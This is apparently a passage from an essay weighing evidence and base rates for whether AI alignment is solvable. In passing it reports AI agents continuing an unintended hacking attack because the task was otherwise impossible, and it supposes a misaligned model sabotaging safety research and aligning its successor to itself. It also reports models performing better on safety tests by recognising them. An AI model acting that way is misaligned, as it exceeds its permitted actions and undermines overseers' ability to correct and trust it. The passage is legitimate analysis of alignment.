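Related results carry over better, because developers can observe how their methods work on existing models, where failures are easy to find. Großmann mentions an investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents recognised that people had not intended the attack but continued it anyway. One reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

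This is evidence against the methods that produced those agents. It is much weaker evidence that no method works, just as a failed algorithm for satisfiability is weak evidence for P ≠ NP. It is even weaker evidence against the weak reading, which requires only that some possible system acts as intended.

Success in aligning present models would also be limited evidence that alignment is solvable. If the main difficulty is judging work that people can't understand, present models are the easiest to align, just as the checked cases of the bunkbed conjecture were the least likely to fail. The partial results on Sendov's conjecture were better evidence because they covered all sufficiently large degrees. Alignment researchers have some results for less capable systems but no comparable result for all sufficiently capable ones.

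Two findings that Großmann cites are reasons to expect the pattern to change. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained models to score well on an imperfect measure of the researchers' real goal. As the training pressure increased, performance on the real goal first rose and then fell. The other finding is that models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refuse harmful requests more often in safety tests, so some measured success may come from recognising the test.

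The optimistic commenter answered this worry by treating alignment like a proof by induction. Claude 3 Opus would be the base case, and each aligned model would help align its successor. But in a proof by induction, the step from one case to the next has to work every time. If each handover had a 99% chance of working, the chance of 20 in a row working would be only 82%. Hubinger thinks the plan might succeed, but he worries that the gap between successive models will grow, and that a misaligned model could sabotage the research and align its successor to itself.

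Suppose developers had a 60% chance of aligning present models well if the middle reading is true and a 50% chance if it is false. A credence of 80% in the middle reading would then rise to 83% after a success and fall to 76% after a failure. The 60% and 50% figures are guesses, but a person would need a strong theory connecting present models to superhuman ones to justify much larger changes.

### Twenty-five years without a solution

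Yudkowsky published an early technical treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI*, in 2001, so one could say that alignment has been open for about 25 years. But few people worked on it for most of that time, and most of the work on language models dates from the last five years. The formula for a fruitless search gives these credences in solvability, starting from 0.8 and ignoring the search for an impossibility proof:

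| Half-life if a method exists | After 5 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 30 years | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 10 years | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The search for an impossibility proof widens the range further. If people would find such a proof as quickly as a method, the credence stays at 0.80. If the half-life is 10 years for finding a proof and 30 for finding a method, the credence rises to 0.93 after 25 years without either. The same history therefore supports a credence anywhere from 0.41 to 0.93, depending on half-lives that nobody knows.

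Measuring effort instead of years narrows this a little. The LessWrong writer estimated that people had put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into alignment, with a central estimate of about 10,000. If a solvable problem of this kind had a half-life of 20,000 person-years, roughly the total effort that steam-engine safety took, then 10,000 person-years without success would lower a credence of 0.8 to 0.74. If the half-life were 3.5 million person-years, the figure for Apollo, the credence would barely change.

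A better reason to ignore the lowest figures is that the formula assumes people would know if they had found a method. Someone who finds a fast algorithm for satisfiability can test it by running it, but a method for aligning superhuman systems can only be tested on a superhuman system, and models still outperform people only in some fields. We would therefore almost certainly have seen no demonstration by now whether or not a method exists, so the Bayes factor is close to 1. The lack of even a convincing theoretical proposal is somewhat stronger evidence that no method exists, since writing one doesn't require a superhuman system.

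### Which past cases to compare it with

Base rates depend on the choice of reference class, and the plausible classes for alignment give opposite answers. Six impossibility claims that set an exact limit all turned out false. They were the old limits for 3SUM, APSP, the Fourier transform and the travelling salesman problem, and the two for multiplying whole numbers. Three claims that ruled out a whole kind of method turned out true. They concerned solving the quintic, squaring the circle and deciding whether Diophantine equations have integer solutions.

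Laplace's rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It gives a new claim of the first kind a 12.5% chance of being true and a new claim of the second kind an 80% chance. The cases are famous ones and not a fair sample, so these figures aren't real base rates. But the gap between them shows how much the credence depends on which class "alignment is impossible" belongs to.

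An impossibility claim about alignment fits neither class well. Like the impossibility claims that held up, it covers a whole kind of method, but those claims specified exactly which tools were permitted. For example, the general quintic can't be solved in radicals, but mathematicians can solve it by other means. Nobody has specified which means alignment researchers may use.

Optimists tend to prefer engineering feats as the reference class. People eventually made steam engines reasonably safe and landed on the Moon. Six of the seven Apollo missions that set out to land succeeded, and three astronauts in the programme died. Apollo passes if the test is whether people managed the feat at least once, but if every mission had to go as intended, it fails, and so would almost any engineering programme. The first test resembles the weak reading of solvability and the second the middle one, so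 choosing an engineering base rate largely repeats the choice of reading. Nobody keeps a full list of feats that engineers tried and abandoned, so even the more favourable base rate, from the first test, is probably too high.

Safety engineering seems the best comparison for a modified middle reading, such as "some method keeps the risk of catastrophe below 1% for fifty years". Engineers have met standards of this kind in other fields, but usually after learning from accidents what to fix, which may not be possible with superhuman systems.

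### Objections to putting a number on it

One objection is that the claim is too vague to have a probability. In Großmann's example, widespread use of AI agents might make people more willing to let them act on their own, so a system could count as aligned partly because it had changed people's minds. Fixing in advance the intentions by which the system will be judged avoids this problem. If the claim also specifies a time limit and a tolerated failure rate, it is precise enough to assign a credence to, although people may disagree about whether it is still the claim they care about.

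The objection that nothing can settle the question is harder to answer. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long, but a computer can check every line, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that researchers can't directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced system is aligned. They can test its honesty, examine its internal activity or study deliberately misaligned models, but they must then judge how far the results apply. Without a checker, a credence can still guide decisions, but people lose the feedback that shows whether their credences are calibrated, so a precise figure such as 97% would be hard to defend. They can at least score themselves on narrower claims that get settled, such as whether a particular monitoring method will still work on next year's models.

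The field is also small, and its members have interests at stake. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their probabilities of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25%, five times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. One critic complained that the organisers had partly chosen people who already shared their outlook. The median for the audience at the Harvard event was higher still, between 40% and 60% before the event began. The questions differed somewhat, but much of the variation probably comes from who was asked.

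These interests favor different beliefs. An AI company benefits if people believe alignment is solvable. A safety researcher has some reason to believe it is hard but possible, because the work would be pointless if it were trivial or impossible. Complexity theorists have interests too, as Williams suggested when he called belief in SETH a convenient worldview. In mathematics, a proof or an algorithm eventually settles the question, whatever people prefer to believe. Alignment has fewer decisive tests of this kind, which is a reason to give more weight to arguments that people can check than to the number of people who accept them.

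The most technical objection is that such probabilities depend on the language used to describe the possibilities. A common way to assign starting probabilities favours simple hypotheses by halving the probability for every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description. Suppose that in one language "the system does what its developers intend" takes 100 bits to describe and a dangerous goal takes 90. The dangerous goal is then favoured by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. A second language might have a built-in term for developers' intentions that shortens only the first description, to 80 bits, which makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 the other way. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* notes that a suitable choice of language can make such a probability as large or small as you like.

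Evidence normally brings people who start with different credences closer together. Astronomers who disagree about an asteroid can track its orbit until their estimates converge. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that this doesn't happen for a catastrophe without precedent, because each year without one fits the optimistic and pessimistic theories about equally well. The two sides may even draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If a new model finds many security flaws, one side may conclude that capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and the other that the warning will prompt governments to act.

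This objection is right about starting points but overstates the weakness of the evidence. It assumes that the rival theories make the same predictions about present systems, and sometimes they don't. Hubinger once gave a 5–10% chance that training a model only to predict text would produce a coherent misaligned system. After several years in which larger models showed no sign of this, he lowered his estimate to 1–5%. His estimate concerns one route to failure, not whether a method for alignment exists, but he changed it in response to the kind of evidence that the objection implies should be missing. The article sensibly proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would precede a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates.

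In mathematics, Gowers's credences also depend on a choice of comparison class. Mathematicians share enough training to choose similar classes, but people who disagree about alignment often don't.

### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose someone hears the sentence "alignment is unsolvable" and isn't sure which reading the speaker means. They give 20% to the strong reading, 50% to the middle one and 30% to the weak one. They think the sentence has a 100% chance of being true on the strong reading, 15% on the middle one and 2% on the weak one. All of these numbers except the 100% are invented for the example.

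| Reading | Weight | Chance that alignment is unsolvable | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 100% | 20.0 points |
| Middle | 50% | 15% | 7.5 points |
| Weak | 30% | 2% | 0.6 points |

The total is about 28%. If the speaker then explains that they didn't mean a universal checker, the listener drops the strong reading. The weights on the other two become 62.5% and 37.5%, and the total falls to about 10%. The whole 18-point drop comes from clarifying the wording, because the listener has learned nothing about AI and their credence in each reading hasn't changed.

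In the earlier example, by comparison, developers succeed in aligning present models and the Bayes factor is 1.2. That success lowers the chance of unsolvability on the middle reading from 15% to about 13%, and the total from 28% to 27%.

Wording doesn't always matter this much. The search formula allowed credences in solvability as low as 0.41, which would make the chance of unsolvability on the middle reading 59%. The total would then be 50% with the strong reading and 38% without it, and the disagreement about the middle reading would matter more than the wording. Two people whose figures differ can therefore find out why by comparing their answers for each reading separately. The 28% is hard to use for anything else, because it is not a credence in any one claim about alignment.
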